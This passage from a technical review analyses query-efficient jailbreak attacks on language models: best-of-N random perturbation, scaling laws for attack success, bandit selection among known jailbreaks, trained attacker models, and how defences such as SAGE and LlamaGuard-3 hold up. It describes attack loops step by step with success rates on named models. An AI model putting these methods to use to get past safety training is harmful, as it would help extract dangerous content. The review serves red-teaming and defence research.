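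The count of *nT* is based on one query per pair, which was enough in their tests because they had switched off the models' sampling randomness. With randomness on, a jailbreak that works 5% of the time will probably fail if it is tried only once. Trying every pair *N* times raises the total to *nTN* queries.

But few attackers need the whole grid. Someone who wants a single behaviour can go through the list once, in at most *n* queries. To find the best jailbreak for a particular model, an attacker can estimate each jailbreak's success rate from a sample of requests. With 100 requests instead of 1,000, the estimates are accurate to within about ten percentage points and the total falls to 10,000 queries. Bandit algorithms, which use fewer queries on jailbreaks that have done badly so far, can reduce the total further.

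### Why yes-or-no feedback gives so little guidance

An attacker who can't try every prompt needs to know which failed prompts came close to working. Suppose only one 20-token suffix works, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. If each reply revealed which tokens were correct, the attacker could find them one position at a time, using at most 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 queries. If every wrong suffix gets the same refusal, the search could take about 10⁹⁰ queries, because a suffix with 19 correct tokens gets the same reply as one with none. Real targets are easier to attack because many different prompts work, but an attacker who sees only text still learns little about how close a failed prompt came.

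An attacker also learns little from a refusal when successes are rare, because they expected it. If one prompt in 1,000 works, a yes-or-no result gives about 0.011 bits of information on average, out of a possible one bit. Until the first success, the attacker has almost nothing to learn from, so a guided search behaves much like a random one.

Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their simplest agent added one token at a time to a request. It earned a reward of 1 if the target's reply contained no standard refusal phrase, and 0 otherwise. In their full method, RL-JACK, the agent instead picks one of ten general strategies, and a helper model writes the prompt. The reward is also graded: it measures how similar the target's reply is to a reference answer from a model without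 safety training. They tested a mixture of the two designs as well:

| What the agent chooses | Reward | Success on Vicuna 7B | Success on Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next token | Yes or no | 0% | 0% |
| One of ten strategies | Yes or no | 70% | 40% |
| One of ten strategies | Graded | 90% | 63% |

The strategy-choosing agent still learned from yes-or-no feedback, but its success rate was 20 to 22 percentage points lower than with graded feedback. Yes-or-no feedback seems to prevent learning mainly when successes are so rare that the agent hardly ever earns a reward. These tests used a loose standard, counting any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The graded reward led to more successes even though the yes-or-no reward trains for exactly this standard.

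In the same experiments, an agent that picked strategies at random succeeded on 2% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama 2. The Vicuna figure is surprisingly low, given that the average hand-written template in Chao and colleagues' tests worked on 56% of behaviours against the larger Vicuna 13B without any learning. The gap between RL-JACK and random choice may therefore exaggerate how much the learning adds.

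### Is random search three times slower?

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical argument against random search. They imagine an *n* × *n* grid with one target square. A searcher who goes through the squares in order needs at most *n*² visits. A searcher who picks squares at random, and may pick the same one twice, has still missed the target after *m* visits with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n^2}\right)^m$$

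On an *n* × *n* grid, the probability that random search misses the target falls to 5% after about 3*n*² visits. On a 10 × 10 grid, 100 ordered visits are certain to find the target, while about 300 random visits find it with 95% probability. Chen and colleagues conclude that random search takes at least three times as long as ordered search.

This argument has little bearing on jailbreaks. The factor of three comes from comparing the ordered searcher's worst case with the number of guesses that gives the random searcher a 95% chance of success. On average, the ratio is only two. More importantly, the ordered searcher is faster only because it never visits a square twice. Random search almost never repeats itself in a space of 10⁹⁰ prompts, so avoiding repeats would save almost nothing. The ordered searcher doesn't use feedback either, so the example isn't evidence that learning helps. Blind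 guessing is also not a fair stand-in for genetic algorithms, the rival attacks the argument targets, because those keep their best prompts and modify them. The reward experiments are much better evidence for RL-JACK than the grid is.

### Best-of-N sampling

If feedback is worth so little, an attacker can do without it. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, showed how far this goes. Their attack is a short loop:

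1. Make random changes to the capitalisation, letter order and characters of a request, keeping it readable.
2. Send the result to the target.
3. Have a judge model grade the reply.
4. Stop if the reply is harmful or after *N* attempts. Otherwise, go back to the original request and change it afresh.

The method needs no attacker model and no training. What it uses instead is a large number of target queries and judge calls.

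Hughes and colleagues ran the loop on 159 HarmBench requests, with up to 10,000 attempts at each, and checked every flagged reply by hand. They counted a reply as a success if it gave any relevant harmful information, even if incomplete. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o, 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 50% to Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 52% to a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a training method meant to interrupt harmful output from inside the model. A single unaltered request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro. All the targets date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

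Most of the successes on the GPT and Claude models came early. With 100 attempts, the success rate was 50% on GPT-4o, at a cost of $9, and 41% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. PAIR, with a similar budget, reached only 2.7% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later test by Qi and colleagues. The two tests used different requests and judges, so the size of the gap means little, but random sampling is clearly competitive with guided search at similar budgets.

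Part of the attack's success comes from asking repeatedly, so Hughes and colleagues compared it with sending the unaltered request 500 times. On three leading models, the random changes raised the success rate by a factor of 3.5 to 22. The researchers suggest that the changes work by making the target's replies more varied, not because any particular change is effective. In support of this, a prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time, so a jailbreak found this way often depends on chance in the reply as well as in the prompt.

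An attacker can also combine random changes with a better starting prompt. Hughes and colleagues added many-shot jailbreaking, which puts a long series of example exchanges before the request. The combined attack needed 274 attempts to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while random changes alone needed about 6,000. Making each attempt more likely to succeed, as the added examples did, can save far more than sampling faster.

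### A scaling law for repeated attempts

Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the number of attempts in a regular way, which they described with a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

Here *a* sets how hard the model is to attack at the start, and *b* sets how quickly ASR rises with more attempts. A graph of −log(ASR) against *N*, with logarithmic scales on both axes, is a straight line with slope −*b*. The slopes were similar for many models, but the starting levels varied a lot.

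The two published rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, give approximate values of *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28. The law then implies a success rate of about 88% at 100,000 attempts. Reaching 99% would take about a billion attempts per behaviour. This extrapolates far beyond the data, but if the law held, the number of attempts needed would rise steeply for the last few behaviours.

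A tester can use the law to estimate the result of a large attack from a small one. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. For text, the average error was 4.4 percentage points. The predictions were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to attack.

They also say that the trend suggests the attack may eventually work on any request. The fitted curve can't support this, because the formula reaches 100% for any positive *a* and *b*. It can't represent a model that would never comply with some requests under any of these changes.

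### How unequal behaviours can produce a power law

A single behaviour does not follow a power law. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* fail is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. With fewer than about 1/*p* attempts, the attacker will probably fail, and with more than a few times that number, the attacker will almost certainly succeed. The average failure rate across behaviours with very different values of *p* can instead follow a power law, which falls much more slowly.

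Let *f*(*p*) describe how the success probabilities are distributed across behaviours. Suppose that for the hardest behaviours, where *p* is close to zero, *f*(*p*) ≈ *c p*^(α−1) for some constants *c* and α. Then for large *N*,

$$1-\text{ASR}(N)=\int_0^1 f(p)(1-p)^N\,dp \;\approx\; c\int_0^\infty p^{\alpha-1}e^{-pN}\,dp = c\,\Gamma(\alpha)\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where Γ(α) is a constant that depends only on α. When the ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to 1 − ASR, so this is the law of Hughes and colleagues with *b* = α.

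After *N* attempts, the behaviours that remain unbroken are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*N*. Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks the easiest of these, leaving about half unbroken if α is 0.28 and a tenth if α is 1. The exponent therefore depends on how many very hard behaviours the test set contains, as well as on how the model responds to the attack.

This derivation covers only high success rates, where −log(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR. At an ASR of 41%, the two values are 0.89 and 0.59. In *Babel*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a wider range of success rates. They generated 7,200 altered versions of each request and used a small language model to measure how far each had moved from the original in meaning. They assumed that a version succeeds if this distance falls within a certain interval, which gives every request its own *p*. Averaging the resulting curves over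 more requests brought the result closer to a straight line. With 150 requests and between 10 and 1,000 attempts, a straight line explained 99.8% of the variation.

Wang and colleagues take the good fit as support for their account of why altered text gets past a model's safety training, but the support is weak because many other sources of unequal odds would also produce a nearly straight line over that range. The simulation does show that differences in difficulty between requests are enough to explain the observed pattern.

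### Is it really a power law?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) argues that the success probability *p* follows a roughly log-normal distribution across behaviours, meaning that log *p* has a bell-shaped distribution. This gives fewer extremely hard behaviours than the power law requires. The share of behaviours still unbroken after *N* attempts therefore falls increasingly steeply on logarithmic scales, so the exponent grows with *N* instead of staying fixed.

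Biroli tested this on open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 400 harmful requests and, on two of the models, 10,000 variations of each request. On one small model, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 after several hundred, without levelling off. The new statistical model, fitted to no more than 100 variations, predicted the share of behaviours still unbroken after up to 10,000 variations to within about 25%. With some judges, a power law fitted to the same data was off by a factor of up to 20.

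Some of this drift would appear even if the older law were exact, because Biroli measures the exponent of 1 − ASR, whereas Hughes and colleagues fitted −log(ASR), and the two differ when the success rate is low. Under the older law, Biroli's exponent would start near zero and rise until it levelled off at *b*, which is about 0.28 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The low starting value is therefore consistent with the older law. But the exponent rises above 2 with no sign of levelling off, which is hard to reconcile with that law, at least for the models Biroli tested.

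Biroli also disputes a claim by Halder and colleagues that the power law eventually gives way to exponential progress, attributing the change to the limited size of the test set. Once an attack has broken nearly all of the 400 requests in a set, the average curve follows the single hardest one, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. When the test was repeated on random subsets of the requests, the curve changed sooner for smaller subsets, as this explanation predicts. A sudden speed-up near 100% success may therefore reflect the test set rather than the model.

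The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which a black-box attacker can't do. Biroli reports that the same structure holds for character changes, but commercial models remain untested. The main judge also flagged many harmless replies as harmful. In a blind check by a human, only 14% of the replies it had flagged on one model were actually harmful. The pattern was the same with a stricter judge, which had 79% of its flags confirmed.

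Both papers suggest that a straight line fitted to a small safety test will underestimate a persistent attacker's success if the exponent drifts upwards. Hughes and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o's curve bent slightly in the attacker's favour, and their forecasts were too low for the easiest targets.

More flexible curves can fail too. Zhang and colleagues tried a forecast based on a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe varying probabilities, and added an allowance for behaviours that never break. In one test, the fitted curve gave 55 broken behaviours at 100 attempts, but they had measured 67. Because the curve missed the data it was fitted to, they made no prediction beyond 100 attempts. They attribute the poor fit to the uneven spread of successes, since some behaviours broke on nearly every attempt and many others broke rarely.

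### Why 444 successes can break fewer behaviours than 23

That unevenness also explains why the two defences that Zhang and colleagues compared on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, lost similar numbers of behaviours despite very different averages. One defence, SAGE, instructs the model to assess a request before answering it, all within a single reply. The other, LlamaGuard-3, is a separate classifier that screens requests before they reach the model. With 100 attempts per behaviour, the results were:

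| Defence | Attempts stopped | Harmful replies out of 10,000 | Behaviours lost if all had equal odds | Behaviours actually lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 99.8% | 23 | About 18 | 12 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 95.6% | 444 | About 99 | 10 |

The expected losses assume that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which gives 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18 and 1 − 0.956¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99. With SAGE's unrounded rate of 99.77%, the expected loss is 21 behaviours. For a given average success rate, equal odds spread the successes across as many behaviours as possible, so these figures are the most an attacker should expect.

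LlamaGuard-3 fell far short of that maximum because its failures were concentrated. All 444 harmful replies came from 10 of the 100 behaviours. The attack sent the same prompt on every attempt at a behaviour, and a classifier nearly always treats the same prompt the same way, so repeated attempts gave the attacker little extra chance of getting past it. When Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test with Llama 3.1 8B as the target, LlamaGuard-3 passed all 100 attempts for 10 behaviours, none for 86, and some for the other four.

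The 23 successful attacks on SAGE were spread over 12 behaviours, about two each. They were much less concentrated than the successes against LlamaGuard-3, which suggests that further attempts on SAGE would break more behaviours. Another hundred identical prompts would probably add little against LlamaGuard-3. So although SAGE has the better average, it may be the worse defence against a more persistent attacker. Nobody has tested this with more attempts.

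SAGE's count depends heavily on chance because there are so few successes. In two earlier runs with a slightly different version of the attack, SAGE lost 15 behaviours in the first and 8 in the second.

### Changing the text or changing the form

An attacker can randomly change characters in a request or use a fixed template to recast it as a different kind of task. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches with 100 attempts per behaviour. Without a defence, the approaches did about equally well on two of three small models. With the SAGE defence in place, random character changes elicited 3, 0 and 0 of 100 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, while recast requests elicited 67, 22 and 15.

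The paper describes this as 9 to 68 times the sum of what its two ingredients achieve alone. The ratio is misleading because one of those ingredients is a single attempt with the recast request, so much of the increase comes from trying 100 times instead of once. A better test, on Llama 3.1 8B, separates the form of the request from how it varies between attempts. The figures are behaviours obtained out of 100:

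| Form of the request | What changes between attempts | No defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Original | Random characters | 89 | 3 | 16 |
| Original | Wording (paraphrases) | 69 | Not tested | 52 |
| Recast | Nothing | 95 | 67 | 13 |
| Recast | Wording (paraphrases) | 99 | 74 | 57 |

The claim in the paper's title, *Depth, Not Breadth*, holds for SAGE but not for the LlamaGuard-3 classifier. Against SAGE, the form of the request matters most. Recasting the request raised the number of behaviours obtained from 7 to 67, and varying the wording as well made no clear difference. Wording matters more against LlamaGuard-3. A fixed recast request obtained only 13 behaviours, but varying its wording raised this to 57, and ordinary paraphrases did almost as well without any change of form.

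The kind of variation matters as well as the amount. Character changes and paraphrases each gave LlamaGuard-3 about 100 different prompts per behaviour, but it let at least one through for 53 behaviours with character changes and 86 with paraphrases. Another classifier, WildGuard, used after a step that standardised capitalisation and spacing, let at least one through for 93 behaviours with character changes and 67 with paraphrases. An attacker's effective number of tries therefore depends on whether the prompts differ in ways that affect the particular filter, as well as on how many there are.

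The standardising step was meant to make random character changes useless by turning many variants back into one. But all 100 variants of a typical request were still different afterwards, because the step did not undo changes to the letters themselves. It also raised the success rate of single attempts on Llama 3.1 8B from 11% to 15%, apparently because the cleaned-up requests were easier for the model to process.

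Many of the successful attacks on SAGE produced replies that were not very harmful. When a model regraded the replies to recast requests and counted only those with usable specifics, the number of successful behaviours fell from 67 to 24 on Llama 3.1 8B, as mentioned earlier, from 22 to 8 on Qwen2.5 7B, and from 15 to 1 on Gemma 2 9B. More than half of the successful replies on Llama 3.1 8B had structure but no real substance. The mix of replies was similar without a defence on the models with enough successes to compare, so the weak answers seem to come from the attack rather than from SAGE. After regrading, recasting still clearly beats random character changes on Llama 3.1 8B, but one success on Gemma 2 9B is too few to show anything.

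### When is a repeated attempt a new attempt?

Repetition can only help if something differs from one attempt to the next. When the prompt is fixed, the difference has to come from randomness in the target. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each defence depended on this by switching the model's sampling randomness off and repeating the attack with recast requests. These are the behaviours lost out of 100:

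| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B, randomness on | Llama 3.1 8B, off | Gemma 2 9B, on | Gemma 2 9B, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 83 | 97 | 74 |
| SAGE | 59 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| SelfDefend | 21 | 13 | 21 | 17 |

SelfDefend uses a separate model, with its randomness always off, to check whether the request is harmful. SAGE has the target make the safety decision and write the answer in the same reply, so each retry gives the attacker a new decision. This explains why SAGE lost so much less when the randomness was off. Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests in a separate step with a fixed outcome. They did not measure how much delay this would add or how many harmless requests it would wrongly refuse. The advantage was also less certain on the one larger model they tested, Llama 3.3 70B.

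The same issue forced them to rerun their own fixed-prompt tests. Every stored reply had looked normal, so reading the replies would not have revealed the error. They measure reply variety by dividing the median number of distinct replies per behaviour by the number of attempts. After the repair, this ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00 in their main tests. A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't always mean that a test is faulty, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same stock refusal also produces identical replies.

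## How much does an attacker save by learning from earlier attempts?

An attacker who has sent a model thousands of prompts knows something about which ones work. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 apply that knowledge to new requests, either by choosing better among existing jailbreaks or by training a model to write new ones. The published savings are large, up to 94% of queries in one case, but they mostly leave out the effort that went into learning.

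### Choosing among known jailbreaks

The bandit attack of Shukla and colleagues starts with a list of published jailbreaks and learns which ones work on a particular model. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. A gambler with several machines to choose from must use some coins to find the one that pays best, and wants to put the rest into that machine. In the attack, each machine is a jailbreak and each coin is a query. The attacker learns whether the chosen jailbreak worked, but not whether the others would have.

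The attack keeps a probability for each jailbreak, at first the same for all of them, and repeats four steps:

1. Take the next harmful request.
2. Draw a jailbreak according to the current probabilities and apply it to the request.
3. Send the result to the target and have a judge mark the reply 1 (harmful) or 0.
4. Update the probabilities.

One algorithm for the last step is EXP3. It gives each of the *n* jailbreaks a weight $w_i$, which starts at 1, and turns the weights into probabilities:

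$$p_i = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j} + \frac{\gamma}{n}$$

After trying jailbreak *a* and getting the result *r*, it changes only that jailbreak's weight:

$$w_a \leftarrow w_a \exp\!\left(\frac{\gamma\, r}{n\, p_a}\right)$$

EXP3 makes a fraction γ of its choices uniformly at random, so it never drops a jailbreak for good. Dividing by $p_a$ compensates for EXP3 choosing some jailbreaks more often than others. With 70 jailbreaks and γ = 0.14, a success raises a jailbreak's weight by 15% if its probability of being chosen was 1/70, but by only 0.4% if that probability was one half. A failure changes no weights, so a bad jailbreak becomes less likely to be chosen only as others succeed.

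Thompson sampling, which did better in the experiments, counts each jailbreak's successes and failures. Before every query, it draws a plausible success rate for each jailbreak from a distribution based on those counts, then tries the jailbreak with the highest rate drawn. A jailbreak with few tries has a wide range of plausible rates, so the method still tries it occasionally.

Shukla and colleagues tested two scenarios. In the transfer attack, the attacker learns probabilities on a set of practice requests, then freezes them and uses them on the target requests. In the continual attack, the attacker keeps updating the probabilities while working on the target requests.

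### What the theory guarantees

Regret measures how much the attacker loses by not knowing the best jailbreak from the start. Let $r_t(i)$ be 1 if jailbreak *i* would succeed on request *t* and 0 otherwise, and let $a_t$ be the jailbreak the attacker chose. Over *T* requests, the average regret is

$$\text{REG} = \max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(i) \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t)$$

If the best single jailbreak would have worked on 80% of requests and the attacker succeeded on 70%, the regret is 0.10. For their main results, Shukla and colleagues compute regret on the test requests only. In the transfer attack, they compare the attacker with the jailbreak that did best on the practice requests. In the continual attack, they compare it with the one that did best on the practice and test requests together.

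Auer and colleagues, who introduced EXP3, proved a limit on its expected regret. For 70 jailbreaks and the 9,036 practice requests in this experiment, the limit is

$$2\sqrt{e-1}\,\sqrt{\frac{n\ln n}{T}} = 2.62\,\sqrt{\frac{70\times 4.25}{9{,}036}} \approx 0.48$$

This is a weak guarantee. If the best jailbreak worked on 80% of requests, EXP3 could succeed on as few as 32% and still meet the guarantee. Even without a jailbreak, the 15 models in the experiment complied with 44% of the test requests on average. The limit also shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√*T*. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 820,000 requests, which is more queries than trying all 70 jailbreaks on all 9,036 requests.

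The guarantee is weak because it covers every possible sequence of results, including one that an opponent arranged to mislead the algorithm. The experiment was much easier than that worst case. The targets never changed, so a jailbreak that did well on the first thousand requests would probably do well on the next thousand. Also, 16 of the 70 jailbreaks succeeded on at least 60% of requests, averaged over the models, and the attacker had to find only one that worked well on its target. The guarantee also covers only the requests on which EXP3 learns. How well its choices work on new requests depends on how similar those requests are to the earlier ones.

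The limit requires γ to depend on *T*, which makes γ about 0.14 here. Shukla and colleagues' printed formula for γ leaves out *T* and would set γ to 1, making every choice random. EXP3 clearly beat random choice in their tests, so the omission is probably a misprint.

### What the bandit attack achieved

The 15 open-weight targets had between 270 million and 120 billion parameters. After practising on the 9,036 requests, the attacker tried one jailbreak on each of 1,239 test requests. Thompson sampling succeeded about 37 percentage points more often than choosing jailbreaks at random, and EXP3 about 27 points more often.

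Shukla and colleagues also had the attacker practise on five subject areas, such as finance and healthcare, and then attack a sixth. These are the average success rates over all six areas and 15 models:

| How the attacker chose | Results seen per practice request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised Weighted Majority | All 70 | 86.2% |
| Thompson sampling | One | 84.6% |
| EXP3 | One | 73.0% |

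Thompson sampling came within two points of an algorithm that used 70 times as many practice queries, which is the best evidence that an attacker does not need the full grid. The result for EXP3 is less impressive because the strongest single jailbreak succeeded on 73% of the test requests when the researchers used it on every model. An attacker who had read a published ranking could therefore have matched EXP3 without any practice.

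Learning was more useful on models with unusual weaknesses. On gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the jailbreaks that did best elsewhere had a success rate of only about 6%, while Thompson sampling found others that reached 49%. Continuing to update during the test added little, raising the success rates of two other algorithms by 5 and 6 points. But the algorithms that see one result at a time did much worse without practice beforehand, when they had to learn from scratch on the 1,239 test requests, which allow about 18 tries per jailbreak.

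The paper's headline success rate of 97% comes from a version that uses more queries. It tries five different jailbreaks on each test request and counts a success if any of them works. This also gives the judge five chances to mistake a harmless reply for a successful jailbreak.

Shukla and colleagues then removed the best jailbreaks to see whether the attack depended on them. With only the ten worst left, several of the algorithms still succeeded on about 50% of requests, compared with about 20% for random choice. They take this as a sign that the attack can work well with weak jailbreaks. But the models complied with 44% of requests that had no jailbreak, so these ten added only about six percentage points even when the attacker chose well. Most of the gain over random choice came from avoiding jailbreaks that made the request less likely to succeed.

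### How much of the saving comes from learning?

Trying all 70 jailbreaks on all 9,036 practice requests takes 632,520 queries. The bandit attack takes 9,036, which is 98.6% fewer. But an attacker could make about the same saving without a learning algorithm by testing each jailbreak on a sample of 129 requests. This would take 9,030 queries and would usually find a jailbreak close to the best.

Shukla and colleagues object that an unlucky order of requests could lead this simple method to a bad choice. They searched for such an order on Llama 3.1 70B and found one in which the first 129 requests favoured a poor jailbreak. The simple method chose that jailbreak and succeeded on 5.1% of the test requests, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2% on the same order. This shows that the simple method can fail, but not that it usually does. An attacker can shuffle the requests, so it would be more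 useful to compare the methods' average success over random orders. Thompson sampling's guarantees also assume that the results don't come in a misleading order.

The main advantage of a bandit algorithm over a fixed sample is that it succeeds more often during practice, which matters if the attacker also wants the answers to the practice requests.

How much an attacker saves by practising also depends on how many requests they have. Practising on 9,036 requests and then sending one query per request takes fewer queries than trying all 70 jailbreaks on each request only if the attacker has more than about 130 requests. The real break-even point is higher, because an attacker who tries the jailbreaks in turn stops at the first success. This attacker is also more likely to succeed, since they can try up to 70 jailbreaks per request instead of one.

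An attacker can send fewer queries to the target by practising on a different model first. After practising on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, EXP3 had an 87% success rate on the 27-billion version, only two percentage points lower than after practising on the target itself. It succeeded much less often against a commercial model. In a small preliminary test, it succeeded on 21% of requests to xAI's Grok after practising on Llama 3.1 8B.

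### Training a model to write new jailbreaks

The bandit attack can't find a jailbreak that isn't on its list. Limbach and colleagues avoid this limit with IHO, which trains an attacker model to write new prompts. The attacker is a diffusion language model, which starts with 32 blank tokens and fills them in step by step, in any order. Each training cycle has five steps:

1. The attacker writes 15,360 prompts for 60 training behaviours, or about 256 per behaviour.
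2. The target replies to each prompt.
3. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 1.
4. For each behaviour, a program pairs the highest-scoring prompts with the lowest-scoring ones. It uses about eight pairs at most and leaves out any whose better prompt scored below 0.35.
5. The attacker trains on the pairs until its average score stops rising.

The next cycle starts with the improved attacker, and there are six cycles in all. The training step is a standard technique called direct preference optimisation. For a better prompt $p^{+}$ and a worse prompt $p^{-}$, it minimises

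$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^{+})}{\pi_0(p^{+})}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(p^{-})}{\pi_0(p^{-})}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the attacker in training would write the prompt, $\pi_0$ is the same probability for the original attacker, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better prompt becomes more likely relative to the worse one, and β controls how strongly training holds the attacker to its original behaviour. The formula doesn't require access to the target's weights or output scores. The target can therefore include filters, and the attacker can still learn from a partly harmful reply.

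Limbach and colleagues compared IHO with other attacks at a budget of 512 target replies per behaviour. They also ran PAIR with its usual limit of 90 queries. These are the success rates on the 60 training behaviours, with IHO's rate on 40 new behaviours in the last column:

| Target | PAIR, 90 queries | PAIR, 512 | Jailbreak-R1, 512 | Untrained attacker, 512 | IHO, 512 | IHO, new behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
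| Qwen2.5 32B | 40% | 68% | 85% | 57% | 88% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 83% | 92% | 68% | 87% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with a filter | 8% | 22% | 38% | 33% | 55% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 33% | 72% | 58% | 73% | 80% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 0% | 5% | 13% | 32% | 62% | 72% |
| The same, with a filter | 0% | 7% | 7% | 13% | 35% | 57% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent adversarial training | 3% | 5% | 22% | 17% | 55% | 45% |
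| Llama 2 7B, continuous adversarial training | 7% | 15% | 42% | 12% | 57% | 53% |

Jailbreak-R1 is an earlier attack that also uses a trained attacker model. The two kinds of adversarial training in the last rows expose a model to attacks on its internal representations so that it learns to resist them.

On Qwen2.5 32B, IHO's lead over PAIR falls from 48 percentage points to 20 when PAIR also gets 512 queries. PAIR never revised a prompt in the 512-query version, so its success rate rose from 40% to 68% because it sampled more, not because it learned more from earlier attempts.

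IHO has no clear lead on the models without extra defences. It lost to Jailbreak-R1 on Qwen2.5 7B and tied with best-of-*N* sampling on Llama 3 8B. The advantage of training appears on the hardened models, where almost every other attack stayed below 35%. IHO also did well on new behaviours, so it had learned something about the targets as well as the 60 requests. The new behaviours were slightly easier on average, which explains part of its higher success rates there. The untrained attacker used longer prompts than IHO and more steps to write them, so comparing the two doesn't fully isolate the effect of training.

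Training can also reduce the number of seriously harmful replies an attack gets. When Limbach and colleagues trained PAIR's attacker model with the same loop, its success rate rose on every target they tested except the one with circuit breakers. On that target, the average harm score rose, but fewer replies passed the strict threshold of 0.8. The researchers suspect that training shifted the attacker's prompts toward milder content, which the target provided more often.

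### What IHO's training costs

The budget of 512 queries covers only the final attack. Training took six cycles of 15,360 prompts, or 92,160 queries, for each target, plus smaller samples to decide when to stop. Without those samples, training used 1,536 queries for each of the 60 training behaviours, three times the budget for the final attack. Counting both training and the final attack, IHO had at least 2,048 queries for each of these behaviours, four times as many as the larger version of PAIR.

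An attacker can make up for the queries used in training by reusing the trained model. To reach a 30% success rate, IHO needed 11 queries per behaviour, compared with 71 for Jailbreak-R1 and 416 for PAIR. At 405 fewer queries per behaviour than PAIR, IHO makes up for its training after about 230 behaviours, more than twice the 100 in JailbreakBench, the test set used here. A company that tests the same model on thousands of requests would save many queries, but someone with only a few requests would not.

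The attacker can also train on one model and attack another. Limbach and colleagues tried this on GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial reasoning model with an undisclosed filter, allowing 128 attempts per behaviour. By the judge's scores, an attacker trained on Qwen2.5 32B succeeded on 92.5% of behaviours, compared with 85% for one trained on GLM itself and 22.5% for Jailbreak-R1. The Qwen-trained attacker sent all its training queries to a model that anyone can download, so the commercial provider saw only the final attack. But an attacker trained on a weak model did poorly against a much more robust one, and vice versa.

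### Carrying successes from one behaviour to the next

Sharing information between behaviours does not require training a model. Gohil (2025), in *Effective and Efficient Jailbreaks of Black-Box LLMs with Cross-Behavior Attacks*, uses a weighted lottery among seed prompts, which a language model writes once at the start. The method, JCB, gives every seed a weight of 1 and then runs this loop:

1. Pick at random a behaviour that the attack has not yet obtained.
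2. Draw a seed in proportion to its weight and replace some of its words with synonyms.
3. Send the prompt to the target and have a judge score the reply.
4. If it succeeds, add 1 to the seed's weight and cross the behaviour off the list.

On HarmBench, JCB needed up to 94% fewer queries than the attacks Gohil compared it with, and its average success rate was 12.9% higher. Given the same number of queries, it succeeded four times as often as the leading alternatives. Its success rate was 37% on Llama 2 7B, a model on which many attacks do poorly. Swapping synonyms was also more than 400 times faster than having a language model rewrite the prompt.

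JCB uses less information from past attempts than the bandit algorithms. It never lowers a seed's weight and does not record how often it has tried each seed. A seed with nine successes is ten times as likely to be picked as a seed with none, even if the second seed has never been tried. Early luck can therefore have a lasting effect. Gohil also tried standard bandit rules, but chose the weighted random draw because it took little compute.

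Part of the saving may come from how JCB allocates its queries. PAIR has a fixed limit for each behaviour, whereas JCB shares one pool across all behaviours. It finishes the easy ones quickly and uses the remaining queries on the hard ones. A fair test of whether sharing successes helps would compare JCB with and without weight updates, keeping the shared pool in both cases.

### Asking the judge what went wrong

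PAIR's attacker model gets a verdict on each reply, but the verdict may not say how to improve the prompt. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, use a judge called Jev that answers several questions about a reply at once. It estimates how likely it is that the reply engages with the request ($P_{\text{engage}}$), and rates how relevant, specific and complete the reply is. The attack, called JSB, scores each reply as

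$$m = P_{\text{engage}} \times S$$

where *S* is the specificity rating, from 0 to 1. A refusal gets a low score, and so does a reply that agrees to help but contains nothing concrete.

JSB runs six conversations with the attacker model in parallel and uses the diagnosis to choose the next step in each. If the score has improved and the reply engages with the request, JSB works on the weaker of specificity and completeness. Otherwise, it switches to another strategy. A conversation that has tried every strategy without progress restarts from the best point any of the six has reached.

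Tan and colleagues allowed each attack ten queries to the target per behaviour. The first row averages five open models on 100 requests from AdvBench, an older test set, and the other rows use the same requests:

| Target | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | JSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 59% | 73% | 60% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% | 22% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39% | 67% | 44% | 78% |
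| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 15% | 4% | 19% |

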